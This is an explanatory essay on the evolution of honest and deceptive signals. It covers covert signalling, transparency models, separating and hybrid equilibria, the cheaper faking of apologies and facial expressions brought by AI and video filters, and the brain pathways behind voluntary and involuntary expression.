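The helper in the envelope game wins trust by giving up flexibility. In other settings, a sender does better by staying vague. Covert signalling, such as a joke that only like-minded listeners understand, helps when people who disagree with the speaker might still be useful partners.

Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation via Covert Signaling*, model when covert signaling is worthwhile. In their model nobody cheats, but people differ in their norms and goals, and two people chosen at random are similar with probability *s*. An overt signal reaches a share *r* of listeners, making similar ones like the sender and dissimilar ones dislike her. Dissimilar listeners never notice a covert signal, so they stay neutral. But it reaches only a share γ*r* of similar listeners, because some of them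 miss its hidden meaning too.

Suppose the sender later needs help and has to work with whoever is nearby. A partner who dislikes her costs her 1 compared with a neutral one, and a partner who likes her is worth an extra β. Overt signalling costs her 1 whenever the partner is dissimilar and received the signal, which has probability (1 − *s*)*r*. Covert signalling costs her β whenever the partner is similar and missed a message that an overt signal would have got across, which has probability *sr*(1 − γ). Cancelling *r*, covert signalling is better when

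1 − *s* > *s*β(1 − γ).

If half the population is similar to her and β = 1, covert signals do better than overt ones even if most of their intended audience misses them. If 80% are similar, she has fewer people to offend, so covert signals do better only if that audience notices them at least three-quarters as often as overt ones.

The result changes when people can choose their partners. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (2018), by the same researchers, lets listeners' attitudes evolve too and mixes two situations. In the first, people tend to pair up with those they like, and similar pairs earn more. This favours listeners who dislike anyone not known to be similar, and overt signals, which sort people more accurately. In the second, people have to work with whoever is there, and dislike makes the work harder. This favours listeners who stay neutral when they hear nothing, and once enough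 listeners are neutral, it favours covert signals.

Covert signalling therefore evolves when people often cannot choose their partners, similar partners are rare, and being disliked is harmful. Covert signals also have to be easy enough to miss that people can infer nothing from silence, and people must not be too good at avoiding those they dislike. In one case from Smaldino and colleagues, the two situations matter equally and only a tenth of pairs are similar. Covert signals take over if each person's dislike lowers the odds of a pair forming by 10%, but overt signals take over if it lowers them by 40%.

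van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, tested the theory with 481 politically engaged Americans. Participants chose political tweets to share with an audience of ten. They earned a cent for every like and lost either half a cent or a whole cent for every dislike. When the number of political opponents in the audience rose from one to nine, participants shared about 0.7 more covert tweets on average. Doubling the penalty for a dislike had no clear effect, perhaps because so little money was at stake.

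Participants also shared about five fewer tweets in total, so their main response to a hostile audience was to say less. The response rates in the experiment explain this, because they made saying nothing cheaper than sharing either kind of tweet. With nine opponents and a one-cent penalty, an overt tweet would lose 6.4 cents on average and a covert one 3.9, since opponents disliked many of the covert tweets too.

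These models leave out cheating, so they cannot show that ambiguity helps people trust each other in a prisoner's dilemma. But they do include a disadvantage of involuntary expression that Frank's model lacks. Everyone in the room can see a blush, and the person blushing cannot show it only to those who would think better of her for it.

### When agents can decline to be read

Many models in which commitment is beneficial assume that agents can display and observe dispositions without lowering their payoffs. In *Evolution of Mindsight and Psychological Commitment among Strategically Interacting Agents* (Rtischev, 2016), displaying and observing are both optional, and each slightly lowers the agent's payoff. A leader moves first and a responder second. Responders are either transparent or opaque, and leaders are either blind or have mindsight, the capacity to observe how a transparent agent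 makes its choices. Individuals inherit these traits rather than choose them, and types with higher payoffs become more common.

One of Rtischev's examples is a trust game, and an earlier draft, *Evolution of mindsight* (Rtischev, 2012), gives the numbers. The leader has 100 and can invest any part of it with the responder, whose work multiplies the investment by five. The responder then returns as much as he likes. Opaque responders keep everything, because leaders cannot see a commitment to return money and so cannot reward it. Transparent responders do best by committing to return 105 to a leader who invests all 100 and nothing to one who invests less. Mindsight costs 2 per game and transparency costs 1.

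When all leaders are alike and all responders are alike, the population is stable only if the leaders are blind and the responders are opaque. Leaders then invest nothing and keep their 100, and responders get nothing. A single transparent responder would reduce its payoff by producing a display that no leader could see, and a single leader with mindsight would reduce its payoff by looking at responders who show nothing.

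A population in which every responder is transparent cannot last. If all of them return 105, a blind leader can trust everyone and save the 2 that mindsight costs. Once enough leaders do this, opaque responders do better than transparent ones, because an opaque responder keeps all 500 from a full investment, while a transparent one keeps 500 − 105 − 1 = 394.

Transparency can still survive in a mixed population. Let *t* be the share of transparent responders and *m* the share of leaders with mindsight. Mindsight saves a leader 100 whenever she meets an opaque responder, so she breaks even on it when 100(1 − *t*) = 2, or *t* = 0.98. An opaque responder earns 500 from each blind leader and nothing from one with mindsight, so he does as well as a transparent responder when 500(1 − *m*) = 394, or *m* = 0.212. With these shares, leaders average 102.9 and responders 394, and responders betray leaders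 in only 1.6% of pairs.

The population circles that point indefinitely without settling there. Over time, the transparent share averages 98% and the share of leaders who look averages 21%. So transparency survives even though agents can do without it. It needs only about a fifth of leaders to look, and it can be very common but never becomes universal.

Getting there from a population of blind leaders and opaque responders is much harder. Leaders in that population invest nothing, so mindsight brings a leader only the extra 5 that a transparent responder offers. Mindsight costs 2, so it is worthwhile only if more than 40% of responders are already transparent. Responders benefit from transparency once about one leader in 400 has mindsight, but leaders have no reason to acquire it at the start. Both traits would therefore have to become common for some other reason first. Frank's mechanism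 had a similar difficulty when cooperators paid for each inspection.

Rtischev assumes that agents can hide their dispositions but cannot display false ones, and notes that a more general model would include false displays. This assumption favors transparency in one respect, but the only uniform population that resists every invader is still the one without transparency.

### What readability costs the sender

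Rtischev's transparent responders lose a small fixed amount of payoff. Real people whose faces reveal their intentions can lose much more, because rivals can read their faces too. Suppose Rose's face shows that she will trust anyone, but she cannot read other people. A defector earns 6 from her and only 2 from another defector, so he will seek her out. A cooperator with an unreadable face would meet defectors only by chance. Frank's cooperators avoid this problem because they can recognise one another and refuse to deal with anyone else.

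Being readable also has disadvantages where nobody is looking for a partner. Küster points out that a predator that cannot tell when its prey is about to notice it may charge too early and give the prey a chance to escape. For people, being readable can carry social risks. Van der Does and colleagues describe a group of women in rural Texas who opposed Donald Trump and met in secret to discuss politics because they feared for their businesses and marriages.

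In bargaining, a person who is easy to read has less room to negotiate. Suppose Rose offers to buy Bill's cap, which is worth 2 to him and 4 to her. A price of 3 would give each of them a gain of 1. But if her face shows that she would pay almost 4, and his shows nothing, he can ask for almost 4 and take nearly all the gain.

Rtischev's other example, the ultimatum game, shows that it matters what a readable person reveals. A proposer offers a share of 100, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder known to accept anything from 5 upwards gets 5. One who is visibly committed to refusing anything below 95 gets 95, because the proposer prefers 5 to nothing. Being readable therefore helps a stubborn responder and hurts a flexible one. It also doesn't guarantee fairness, since it lets the stubborn responder take almost everything.

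As a rough calculation, suppose being readable gains Rose 1 in each encounter with a possible partner, the most that the opening table allows, and loses her 1 in each encounter with a rival or a hard bargainer. She benefits overall only if more than half of her encounters are with possible partners. If 90% of the population are cooperators, the gain falls to 0.4 and that proportion must be above 71%. It must be higher still if receivers keep part of the saving.

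If Rose could show her feelings to partners and hide them from rivals, she would keep the gains from expression and avoid the losses. This is the strongest reason to expect selection to favour the ability to control expression. People seem to adjust their faces to their audience, even an imagined one. In an experiment Küster describes, people who believed a friend was watching the same films elsewhere smiled more at the funnier ones. When they believed the other viewer was a stranger, their smiling did not depend on how funny the film was. Küster also cites evidence that six-month-old infants can regulate their expressions of distress, and he suggests that competition between siblings for care could make a perfectly accurate display a poor strategy even at that age.

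But control also has a drawback. Once Bill knows that Rose can look friendly whenever it suits her, he can infer much less from her friendly face.

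## The cost of faking and what keeps signals honest

Even if Rose controls every muscle in her face, Bill can rely on her smile provided that she would lose more by faking it than she would gain from his trust. Trust depends on how much a faker would lose. An involuntary expression is the extreme case, a sign that nobody could fake without losing more than they could bear.

### When a signal separates honest senders from fakers

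Suppose a sender gains *B* when a receiver believes a signal, and that sending it costs an honest sender *c* and a faker *f*. Honest senders will send it and fakers will not if

*c* < *B* < *f*.

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) states the same condition in terms of net payoffs. The type that sends the signal gains by sending it, while the type that stays silent would lose by sending it. Game theorists call the result a separating equilibrium, because the receiver can tell the types apart. If the signal brings a benefit of 3 and costs 1 to send honestly but 5 to fake, an honest sender gains 2 and a faker would lose 2.

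The two types may also gain different amounts from being believed, and in the cap game defectors gain more. If Rose declines someone, he keeps his own cap, worth 2. If she accepts him, a cooperator gets 4, a gain of 2, and a defector gets 6, a gain of 4. A signal that only cooperators will send must therefore cost cooperators less than 2 and defectors more than 4. A signal that costs both types the same cannot work, because any cost high enough to deter defectors would also deter cooperators.

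Longer relationships reverse this. A cooperator who expects ten swaps with Rose gains 20 if she accepts him, while a defector gains 4 once before she drops him. A gift that requires either of them to give up 5 is now convincing, because only the cooperator would still come out ahead. In a single exchange, a signal is convincing only if it is harder to fake than to send honestly. A blush looks attractive as a solution because it takes the honest sender no effort and a faker cannot produce one at will.

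### Honest signals need not be expensive

The separating condition requires *f* to be large but allows *c* to be zero, so a signal can be honest without burdening honest senders. Many people have concluded otherwise from the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. According to that principle, a peacock's tail is believable because it is a burden.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, use a toy model to show that honest signals need not be costly. Animals differ in quality, and each wants to seem better than it is. A signal is harmless unless it exaggerates the animal's quality, in which case it is lethal. Every animal then signals its true quality at no cost. A much milder penalty also works. If each point of exaggeration brings a benefit of 1 and a penalty of 2, a three-point bluff gains 3 and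 loses 6. Lachmann and colleagues prove that even when costs rise smoothly, the cost of honest signaling can be arbitrarily close to zero if costs rise steeply enough around the true value. Some signals cannot meet this condition. If begging attracts predators to a nest, it is as dangerous for a hungry chick as for a full one, so honest begging has to be costly.

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) extends the proof to a general class of signalling games. An honest signal can have any cost, even a negative one, which means the sender would benefit from sending it even if nobody responded.

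In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), 196 students in Budapest played a signalling game for 20 rounds at a time. Senders were secretly of high or low quality, and they earned 1,200 forints if they persuaded a receiver to hand over a resource. Receivers earned the same for giving to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. In one treatment, the stronger of two signals cost high-quality senders an extra 200 forints and low-quality senders an extra 1,500, so the separating condition held. Senders then signalled honestly 71% of the time, compared with 56% when the extra cost was 1,500 for both types and 49% when there was no extra cost. Honesty hardly changed whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the strong signal (60%), sent it free (57%) or received 100 for sending it (59%).

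So the cost of faking mattered, not the cost of honesty. But even in the best condition, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time. One reason is that about a third of high-quality senders were still not using the strong signal in the last rounds, although they would have earned more by using it. Honest signalling can be stable where the separating condition holds, but real people may only partly reach that outcome.

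### Production costs, constraints and punishment

Faking a signal can be costly because of the effort of making it, a physical constraint, or what receivers do to a liar afterwards. Lachmann and colleagues contrast the peacock with the sparrow. A peahen cannot check a male's genetic quality before she mates, and she cannot punish him if the chicks turn out sickly, so the deterrent must be the burden of growing and carrying the tail. A male sparrow's black bib, which advertises fighting ability, takes very little effort to grow. Other sparrows can test the claim by picking a fight, and they attack weak birds with big bibs. Lachmann and colleagues predict costly signals where interests conflict and receivers cannot verify the claim, and low-cost signals otherwise.

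Some signals are honest because a physical constraint makes them impossible to fake. For example, stripes that make an animal's size easier to judge will make a small animal look small. Blushing seems to be constrained in this way too. Over many generations, though, a constraint is also a kind of cost, which is whatever it would take to evolve a way around it. Bill's inability to blush on purpose explains why Rose can trust his blush today, but not why his ancestors never evolved the ability to fake one, if it would have benefited them.

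These deterrents also fail in different ways. Signals that are hard to produce tend to become easier to produce, because selection favours any sender that finds an easier way to make them. Receivers, however, decide how severely to punish, and they have little reason to be more lenient with liars. Punishing can harm them too, since a sparrow that tests a rival may lose the fight. Punishment can instead fail when receivers misread a signal, so an honest bird with a smudged bib can get attacked.

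Punishment also requires that somebody can find the liar. Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000), in *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, show that low-cost signals can evolve despite conflicting interests if individuals meet repeatedly. A stranger who walks off with Rose's cap is out of reach, so she has to rely on production costs and constraints. According to Cronk, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, selection favours hard-to-fake signals when the interests of senders and receivers conflict as classes but those of a particular sender and receiver converge. This fits the cap game well, because strangers in general would like Rose to trust them whatever they intend, while Rose and an honest Bill both gain if she can tell that he is honest.

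### Signals that are honest only some of the time

A signal need not collapse when faking it reduces a defector's payoff too little to satisfy the separating condition. Suppose only a quarter of the strangers Rose meets are cooperators, so that she would decline someone she knew nothing about. Making a friendly gesture reduces a cooperator's payoff by 0.25 and a defector's by 1, much less than the 4 a defector gains if she accepts him. If only cooperators made the gesture, Rose would accept everyone who made it, and every defector would start making it. She would then stop accepting anyone, and defectors would stop making the gesture because they gained nothing from it.

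The game has a hybrid equilibrium in which a third of defectors make the gesture and Rose accepts a quarter of the people who make it. Half the people making the gesture are then cooperators, so accepting one of them is worth 4 × ½ = 2 to Rose, the same as declining. A defector expects 4 × ¼ = 1 from the gesture, which is what it costs him, and a cooperator expects 2 × ¼ = 0.5, twice what it costs her.

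The gesture doubles Rose's estimate of the chance that she has met a cooperator. Yet she still earns 2 on average, the same as if she turned everyone away, and three-quarters of the cooperators who make the gesture get nothing for it. Informative signals can therefore persist indefinitely while doing very little for cooperation.

Hybrid equilibria may be easier to reach than full honesty. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated begging in which a chick could use either a signal that reduced its chance of survival enough to guarantee honesty or one that reduced it too little to do so. In most of 1,000 randomly drawn versions of the game, partial honesty with the second signal was more likely to evolve than full honesty with the first. The exceptions were versions in which signaling barely affected survival.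 Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* reached a similar conclusion for the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which workers take degrees to prove their ability. Both results concern simplified evolutionary dynamics, and in Kane and Zollman's simulations nobody could punish a liar.

Evidence from the field is thin. Some female white-necked jacobins, a species of hummingbird, have the bright plumage of males, and other birds attack them less and leave them more nectar. If every female did this, the disguise would stop working. In Johndrow's *Cloaked in Color*, Zollman describes an equilibrium in which some females "lie" and other birds sometimes believe them. The behavior of blue-footed boobies is harder to interpret. Scientific American's *Hunger Game* quotes the biologist Hugh Drummond on how the parents may ignore a begging chick for 20 minutes and then feed it. They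 might be responding at random, as the theory predicts, or they might be waiting for the fish to digest.

### What deceivers pay

In the examples so far, the amount an agent loses by faking is set in advance. In other models, deception evolves, or reputations and responses do, and the loss depends on what the other agents do.

Andrews (2002), in *The influence of postreliance detection on the deceptive efficacy of dishonest signals*, starts from the fact that receivers who rely on a false signal of intent usually soon find out it was false. The best deceivers may then get the worst reputations. In situations like the prisoner's dilemma, a predictable defector makes a better partner than an unpredictable one. If Rose sees the defection coming, she keeps her 2, and if she doesn't, she ends up with 0. In Andrews's mathematical model, the trade-off between short-term gain and later reputation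 often favours signals that deceive imperfectly over both perfect honesty and perfect deceit. The result depends on people choosing partners for their predictability and on reputations following the deceiver, so it doesn't apply to a con man who changes towns every week. Where these conditions hold, a liar may be better off with a face that sometimes gives him away, which is an explanation for leaky faces that doesn't need Frank's honest cooperators.

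*Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression* (Correia da Fonseca, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) models reputation differently. Fifty agents play prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners, and many cooperate only with agents in good standing. Each agent inherits a strategy and, separately, an emotional profile. Agents with a cooperative profile display joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting someone, while agents with a competitive profile do the reverse. Observers normally judge agents by their actions alone, but with some probability they also consider emotion. When they do, an agent in good standing that defects keeps its standing if its profile is cooperative.

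The more often observers considered emotion, the more cooperation evolved, but cooperation collapsed when they always considered it. Agents sometimes defect by mistake, and displaying regret protected honest agents from losing their good standing over one slip. If observers consider emotion nine times in ten, a habitual defector who displays regret loses its good standing after ten judgements on average and cannot regain it without cooperating. If observers always consider emotion, the defector never loses its standing. Displaying regret in this model does not reduce an agent's payoff or depend on its strategy, so regret is useful only because observers sometimes ignore it. They would not need to ignore it if defectors could not feign it.

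Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve together with what people want. Cleverer agents pay for their cleverness, and when they meet simpler ones they have some chance of deceiving them completely about their preferences and intentions. Whenever deception fails, or the two are equally clever, each sees the other's preferences. For nearly all games, only outcomes that maximise the players' total payoff can be stable. Such an outcome is stable if the gain from deviating is smaller than the "effective cost of deception", which is the lowest available ratio between the cost of extra cleverness and the probability that it deceives the simplest agents. (This second result needs some way to punish a deviator, which the cap game has.)

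In the cap game, cheating a cooperator raises an agent's payoff from 4 to 6, a gain of 2. If the extra cleverness lowers the payoff by 0.5 and works one time in five, the loss per successful deception is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This is more than the gain, so cooperation is stable. If it works half the time, the loss per success is only 1, and cooperation is not stable. Universal cheating isn't stable either, because newcomers who recognise one another could cooperate among themselves and do better. That depends on the assumption that equally clever agents can read each other, so the model already includes much of the transparency that Frank wanted to explain.

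*Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) found that deception can become more common when deceivers must give up more to deceive. Its model population contains conditional cooperators, plain defectors and disguised defectors, who incur a fee to pass as cooperators. In one version, two cooperators earn 1 each, cheating a cooperator earns 1.3, the victim loses 0.3, and two defectors earn nothing. Cooperators may detect plain defectors but never detect disguised ones. The agents occupy a grid, where each plays with its four neighbours and tends to copy successful ones. Over a range of fees, a higher fee led to more disguised defectors.

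The reason is easiest to see if agents meet at random and cooperators always spot plain defectors, who then earn 0. For all three types to coexist, cooperators and disguised defectors must also earn 0. A disguised defector earns 1.3 times the share of cooperators, minus the fee, so a higher fee requires more cooperators for disguised defectors to exploit. It then takes more disguised defectors to keep the cooperators' earnings down to 0.

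| Fee for the disguise | Cooperators | Disguised defectors | Plain defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 26% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 51% | 33% |

The higher fee hurts plain defectors because there are more cooperators who refuse to deal with them. On the grid they eventually die out, and after that, raising the fee does reduce deceit. When the fee exceeds about 0.4, only cooperators survive, unless they are poor at spotting plain defectors. Removing plain defectors leaves more room for disguised ones, which is also why better detection doesn't always help cooperators. All this depends on the disguise being perfect. Szolnoki and Perc note that if cooperators could see through it, the fee would always put disguised defectors at a disadvantage.

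*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) models signals that start with no meaning. Each agent inherits a tendency to send certain signals and a rule for which signals to reward with cooperation. Each of the 100 available signals has a cost that is the same for every agent, so cost cannot separate honest agents from cheats. Partial cooperation still evolved in the prisoner's dilemma, although most encounters paired a cooperator with a defector. Costly signals spread when they attracted enough cooperation to cover their cost. Cheats then adopted them, they stopped working, and other signals replaced them.

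A simplified calculation that treats signals and responses as statistically independent predicts no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation arises in the simulations because agents that share a rare signal tend to be relatives who also inherited the habit of rewarding it. Each new signal is in effect a short-lived green beard, which works until falsebeards, agents that display the signal without cooperating, appear. Frank suggested a changing mark of this kind. In the simulations, the changes draw on a stock of 100 ready-made signals. Human faces have fewer signals, and blushing has presumably meant much the same thing for a very long time.

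### When faking gets cheaper

Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the term "mental proof" for an observable action that certifies something unobservable about a mind. Their main example is a careful apology. Working out what went wrong takes effort, so a thorough apology shows that the writer values the relationship. It also shows that the writer understands the harm, since they couldn't otherwise describe it accurately. A heartfelt apology still fails if it misses the point, as does an accurate one that looks effortless.

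Language models can supply both the effort and the apparent understanding. The effect on a signal depends on how they change the two costs. The table starts from the earlier example, where the benefit was 3.

| | Honest cost | Faking cost | Benefits at which the signal works | Result at a benefit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 5 | 1 to 5 | Works |
| AI halves both costs | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Fails, as fakers net 0.5 |
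| AI makes faking as cheap as honesty | 1 | 1 | None | Fails |
| AI cuts both costs to near zero | About 0 | About 0 | Almost none | Fails |

In the row with halved costs, faking still costs five times as much as honesty, but the signal fails at a benefit of 3 because the cost of faking has to exceed the benefit, whatever its ratio to the honest cost. The signal still works for small stakes. People could keep using such an apology to mend a minor quarrel, but it would no longer be enough after a serious betrayal.

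Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the damage to fall mainly on people who have no other way to establish trust. A thoughtful email from an unknown student in a country without reliable credentials might once have persuaded a busy professor to help. Now anyone can produce that email, while a student from a famous university can still point to their affiliation. They also concede that losing a signal is sometimes beneficial. Honest senders each gave up 1 to prove themselves, and they are better off if a less demanding proof replaces it.

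Conversation offers some protection, because a victim can ask questions the person apologising did not prepare for. Wojtowicz and DeDeo compare this with interactive proofs in cryptography, in which a verifier repeatedly challenges someone who claims to know a secret. The protection fails if the person apologising can consult a model before answering.

### Apologies written by AI

Experiments support the idea that people read effort into apologies. In Scientific American's *Why Some Apologies Feel Hollow*, the psychologist Shiri Lev-Ari reports that people use longer words, though not rarer ones, when they apologise on Twitter than in their other tweets. She interprets this as taking on effort without burdening the reader. In a second study, described by the British Psychological Society, participants judged sentences with longer words to be more apologetic. But typing "recognise" instead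 of "see" takes only about a second more, so the effort is unlikely to have deterred insincere people even before AI. Longer words seem to be more of a convention that stands for effort, and a language model can follow that convention effortlessly.

People value an apology less when they know that AI was involved. *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, by Glikson and Asscher, reports three studies built around a conflict at work. According to Wojtowicz and DeDeo, these studies found that heavy use of AI made an apology seem less sincere and forgiveness less likely, while using it to correct spelling or grammar did no harm. Scott Claessens and colleagues found that people tolerated AI help with code or a daily schedule but penalised it heavily in love letters, apologies and wedding vows, where they saw a lack of effort, according to an article from the University of Guelph.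 General dislike of AI would not obviously explain either result, but the second fits the fact that a wedding vow, unlike code, is supposed to show something about the person who makes it.

Recipients often don't know that AI wrote a message. In 2026 Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague showed AI-generated messages, including an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 Americans aged 18 to 84. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the messages, some that AI had, and some that it could be either, and told the rest nothing. According to the University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was written by AI*, people who knew that a message came from AI thought less of the sender. But most of those who were told nothing did not consider that AI might have written it, including people who used AI for their own writing.

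Insincere apologisers currently have an advantage, because faking an apology now takes almost no effort and recipients still respond as if it took more. The separating condition implies that this cannot last, since more people will send such apologies and recipients will eventually notice. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the same prediction about opinions posted online. Fake opinions persuade readers only until they catch on, and after that readers discount sincere opinions too. Nobody knows how long the adjustment will take for apologies, but it will hurt people who write their own, because recipients will discount those as well.

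### Expressions on a screen

If a well-written letter no longer proves remorse, a blush or a cracking voice should become more valuable. If half of all strangers are cooperators, and fakes became so easy to produce that vetting was useless, the value of a readable expression to Rose would double from 1 to 2. It cannot rise further, because she can always keep her own cap. This is an inference from the model. The apology experiments do not test it, because they concerned written messages.

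The inference also assumes that Rose sees Bill's actual face. On a video call, software may have altered the image, so what she sees no longer depends only on blood vessels that Bill can't control. A filter that evens out skin tone can hide a blush, even if he switched it on only to look less tired, and face-editing software can add a blush he never had. So Rose can no longer trust either the presence or the absence of a blush.

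Partial honesty would not help much. In the hybrid equilibrium, Rose accepted a quarter of the people who made the friendly gesture because faking it cost a defector 1 for a possible gain of 4. If software cuts that cost to 0.1, she can accept only one in 40 before faking becomes profitable, and the gesture is worth only 0.05 to a cooperator. Kane and Zollman found that partial honesty rarely evolves when the cost is this close to zero.

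One remedy is to make faking harder or riskier again. Wojtowicz and DeDeo favour a clear distinction between what people produce with AI and what they produce without it. For video, that might mean cameras that certify unedited footage, or penalties for passing off an altered face as a real one. As with the sparrow's bib, penalties would work only if receivers could detect the alteration and find whoever made it.

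The other remedy is to meet in person. Suppose the trip costs Bill 1 and Rose's trust is worth 3 to him. If he is honest, he gains 2 by going. If he would have to fake the expression, he stays home as long as faking it face to face would cost him more than another 2. Bodily expression then keeps its value, but honest people have to pay for the trip.

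## How an expression comes to be outside voluntary control

Bill's trip to see Rose is worthwhile only if his body shows her things he cannot control. It is puzzling that natural selection left him without that control, since someone who could show goodwill to partners and hide fear from rivals would do better. According to the article in Emotion Researcher, Darwin thought most facial expressions were remnants of useful reflexes or overflows of nervous excitation, and informed observers only by accident. That would make them cues, and the expression hypothesis requires some of them to have become signals later.

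### From reflex to signal

*The origin of smiling, laughing, and crying* (Graziano, 2022) starts from the reflexes that protect the body. In the 1920s, Strauss filmed people while firing a pistol behind their heads. Their eyes squeezed shut and their cheeks bunched upwards to shield them, which lifted the upper lip and exposed the teeth. Their shoulders rose, their torsos curled forward and their arms came in over the abdomen. The muscles around the eyes can start contracting within 5 milliseconds. A second set of reflexes, which takes about 30 milliseconds, protects whichever part of the body is under threat. For example, some neurons in a monkey's cortex fire when an object approaches its left cheek, and stimulating them electrically makes the monkey squint, turn its head away and raise its left arm.

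These reflexes are easy to see and reveal something about the animal. A calm person may barely tighten the muscles around the eyes, while an anxious one flinches with the whole body. They are also dangerous to suppress. Suppose flinching prevents an injury that would do 20 units of harm, and the danger is real in one encounter out of 20, so the reflex is worth 1 unit per encounter on average. If showing fear does 0.3 units of harm per encounter, an animal that stopped flinching would be worse off by 0.7 units. Selection would therefore preserve the reflex, even though showing fear only harms the animal.

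Observers can then evolve to use the information. In Graziano's example, monkey B looms over monkey A, and A flinches hard. B gains no rank by beating an animal that is already giving way, so B saves energy and avoids risk by backing off. If B did better by pressing the attack, selection would shrink A's flinch as far as safety allowed. Once B backs off when it sees a flinch, A benefits from producing something similar when nothing is about to hit it. A separate mechanism in A's brain produces this imitation, which is larger and lasts longer than the reflex.

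Graziano proposes that the human smile began this way. A strong smile narrows the eyes, raises the cheeks and exposes the upper teeth, much as walking into bright sunlight does. He compares the smile to a stick insect, which came to look like a twig because of how birds respond to twigs, not because it evolved from one. Laughter may have begun in play fights, as an exaggerated defensive reaction that signalled to the attacker that a blow had got through and that it was time to ease off. Sobbing resembles the reaction to a punch in the face, including the watering eyes, and it brings comfort from others. Graziano calls the laughter proposal speculative and says the reaction to a punch is only one possible origin for crying.

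On this account, the display manipulates the observer. The smile evolved because it makes B less aggressive, not to inform B of anything, and a person who cries can get comfort even when nobody has hit him. Such a display is a signal if observers still gain on average by responding, and a coercive display, in McCullough and Reed's sense, if they don't. B probably gains if backing off usually avoids a pointless fight.

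Each step in Graziano's theory benefits the animal that takes it, so the theory does not need the partner's benefit to explain why selection favours the sender's behaviour. But the sender benefits by calming an aggressor, which is different from showing a stranger that he will keep a bargain. The theory also explains why a flinch is hard to suppress, since eyes need protecting, but this reason does not extend to the smile, which comes from a separate mechanism that protects nothing. A would do best to smile whenever smiling was useful. Graziano's theory therefore explains what smiles look like better than it explains why anyone would have trouble faking them.

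### How the brain moves the face

The muscles of facial expression receive their input from the facial nucleus, a cluster of motor neurons in the brainstem. For voluntary movements, the facial nucleus receives input from the primary motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex, as Adolphs explains in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (2026). Input for involuntary emotional expression comes from deeper structures such as the amygdala and hypothalamus, mostly through relays such as the cingulate motor cortex, on the inner surface of the brain. People also have considerably more voluntary control over the lower face than the upper face, which is more active in genuine emotion. This is partly why researchers have paid so much attention to the Duchenne smile, in which the muscle around the eye contracts as well as the one that raises the corners of the mouth.

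Evidence from patients with localised brain damage suggests that the outer parts of the frontal cortex control voluntary facial movements and the inner parts control emotional ones. *From seeing to showing* (Lee, Hwang and Kim, 2026) also cites imaging work that found separate cortical regions for spontaneous and voluntary smiles. If completely separate brain pathways controlled the two kinds of smile, a voluntary smile might look different from a spontaneous one.

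Recent recordings from macaques suggest that the separation is less sharp. Ianni, Vázquez and colleagues (2026), in *Facial gestures are enacted through a cortical hierarchy*, recorded single neurons in both sets of areas. Activity in the outer areas changed within milliseconds, while activity in the inner areas was slower and more stable, according to Rockefeller University's *How the brain creates facial expressions*. In related work on the same data, the team found that the areas operate as one network whose coordination depends on the movement. This is consistent with the anatomy, since *Neural Synchrony Links Sensorimotor Cortices in a Network for Facial Motor Control* lists five cortical face areas, some inner and some outer, that all project directly to the facial nucleus. In humans, the emotional and voluntary systems share both that nucleus and the supplementary motor area, according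 to *Structural neuroanatomy of human facial behaviors*. A felt smile and a posed one may therefore differ more in the pattern of activity across the network than in which parts are active, which would make it more plausible that people can learn to imitate a felt smile well.

The muscles that move the face are of the same general type as those that move a hand, but a blush depends on blood vessels in the skin, which the autonomic nervous system controls. Tears are also an autonomic response. People can influence such responses only indirectly. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people viewed unpleasant material while either distancing themselves from it or immersing themselves in it, and the choice of strategy changed their autonomic activity. Someone who controls a blush this way changes the underlying emotion. An actor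 who blushes by remembering a humiliation really is embarrassed, though not about anything in the scene.

Studies cited in Emotion Researcher found that people can deliberately produce Duchenne smiles, so crinkled eyes are a less reliable sign of enjoyment than they once seemed. People can also hide an emotion, but according to Lee and colleagues, those who suppress an expression show less, feel about the same, and become more physiologically aroused. Arousal makes a poker player's hands shake, so a person who keeps his face still may give himself away elsewhere. These findings concern people following an experimenter's instructions. Someone who had practised for years, with money at stake, could presumably do more.

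### Why weak control might be worth having

So far, weak control looks like a limitation that selection has not removed. It might also be useful, because an expression that people can produce at will can stop being evidence about them. Suppose that half the population are cooperators, and that 80% of cooperators and 20% of defectors greet strangers in a warm voice. Hearing the warmth raises Rose's estimate that she has met a cooperator from 50% to 80%. If half the defectors learn to produce it whenever they like, 60% of defectors sound warm, and her estimate rises only to 57%. If three-quarters of them learn, the warmth is as common among defectors as among cooperators, and she learns nothing from it.

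This argument allows Bill to keep most of his thoughts private, as long as Rose can rely on the few that matter to the deal. But he must not be able to change those few on demand. Not understanding his own motives might even help, because a man who doesn't know why he keeps his promises will find it harder to talk himself out of keeping them.

Every benefit in this argument goes to Rose or to people in general, but individuals gain by controlling their own warmth. The first defector who gains control sounds warm to everyone instead of to one stranger in five, and Rose still treats his warmth as good evidence. An honest person also gains, by sounding warm to 100% of strangers instead of 80%. Selection would favour control in both types until warmth was worthless as evidence, much as herders can ruin a shared pasture although each would prefer it to survive.

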